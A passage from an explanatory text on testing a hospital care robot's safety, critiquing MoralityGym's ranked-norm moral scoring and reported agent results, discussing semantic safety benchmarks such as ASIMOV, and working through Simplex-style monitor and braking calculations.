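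The designers calculate the moral score by ranking a set of norms and measuring how well the agent follows each one. They weight higher norms so heavily that even a small improvement on one counts for more than perfect behaviour on all those below it. In one scenario, five people die if the agent does nothing, three die if it flips a switch, and one dies if it pushes a bystander onto the track. With the two norms in the paper's example, the formula gives these scores, where 1 is perfect.

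| Action | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm ranks first | Score if minimising harm ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

In *MoralityGym*, when avoiding personal harm ranks first, an agent that lets five people die scores only 0.002 less than one that saves two of them. A tester therefore can't learn much from a high total score about how well an agent follows lower-ranked norms, and should look at the separate scores for each norm, which *MoralityGym* also reports.

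The results for learning agents need the same care. An agent whose reward included a penalty for moral violations had the best score in all 14 reported combinations of scenario and ranking, ranging from 0.786 to 0.996. An agent that learned only from the task reward never scored above 0.520. A third, whose training was meant to keep violations under a limit, did worse than random choice in 13 of the 14. But random choice scored 0.955 in one scenario, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing what an agent could get by chance.

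Two of the rankings are called "dual-process". Following Greene's theory, they put avoiding direct personal harm above minimising total harm, but the agents scored with them don't need to have two processes. The norms must also have a strict order. The designers acknowledge that this excludes tragic dilemmas, where two norms have equal force. The care robot's choice between a burn and a fall may be such a dilemma.

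*MoralityGym* counts trolley speed as time pressure because a faster trolley leaves the agent fewer steps. But the trolley moves only when the agent does, so a program that computes for an hour before each move scores the same as one that answers in a millisecond. The benchmark also evaluates each agent over only 100 episodes by default. By the rule of three, even a perfect result would show only that the agent fails in fewer than about 3% of episodes.

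A designer could test fast responses by letting the trolley advance one square every 0.1 s, whether or not the agent has chosen, with "stay put" as the default. Wen and colleagues' real-time games worked in much the same way, but without moral norms.

### Semantic safety benchmarks

Robot developers also test semantic safety, the ability to recognise dangers that depend on what things are and not only on where they are. For example, a robot could endanger a confused patient by putting hot soup within reach, even if it never touched anyone. In 2025, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV, a semantic safety benchmark whose questions draw on hospital injury reports and images of real scenes. ASIMOV-2.0, released later that year, added video and physical limits such as how much weight a robot can carry.

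A tester could use such questions to check whether the care robot's planner understands that soup can burn someone. They would be much less useful for testing its brake reflex, which receives only a distance and a speed. The benchmarks score a model's judgement of a scene, not a robot's movements, so a good result doesn't show that the robot would have acted within 0.81 s. The tester still has to put the robot in front of a moving dummy and time its response.

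### Monitors that take over

Since no test covers everything, engineers can also check the fast response while the robot is working. In a Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally drives the machine, while a simple monitor keeps checking whether a fallback action could still prevent an accident. The monitor switches to the fallback just before it would be too late. Engineers then need to verify only the monitor and the fallback, which are much simpler than a neural network. *MoralityGym* mentions a related method from reinforcement learning called shielding, in which a separate component blocks unsafe actions.

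The care robot's fallback could be hard braking, with a monitor that runs every 0.01 s. Because of the time between checks, the monitor needs slightly more room than the hand-written reflex. When the robot is moving at 1.5 m/s, the monitor has to act at 0.80 m for a person standing still and at 1.26 m for someone walking towards the robot at 0.5 m/s.

A proof that this works holds only under its assumptions. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking power and the monitor acts at 1.26 m, the robot will hit even a person standing still, at about 0.46 m/s. The monitor and the fast response may also fail together. If each fails to detect one person in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss the same person once in a million encounters, but if they share a camera, this could happen in close to one encounter in 1,000.

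Unlike the benchmarks, a monitor works under real time pressure, but it measures no moral quality beyond the condition its engineers gave it. Testers can still use its log to estimate how often the fast response fails to act in time. Six takeovers in 2,000 encounters would mean a failure rate of about 0.3%, and the hospital would learn this without waiting for injuries.

The fallback also has to be safe for everyone, including the seated patient, so it would need to be gentle braking. This takes 2.2 m if the person ahead is walking towards the robot. The person steps out only 2 m ahead, so no monitor can guarantee a gentle stop at 1.5 m/s.

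At 1.4 m/s it can only just stop in time, but it would have to brake the moment anyone appeared, leaving the fast response and the planner no time to influence what it did. At 1 m/s, they would have about half a second to find a better option before the monitor took over.
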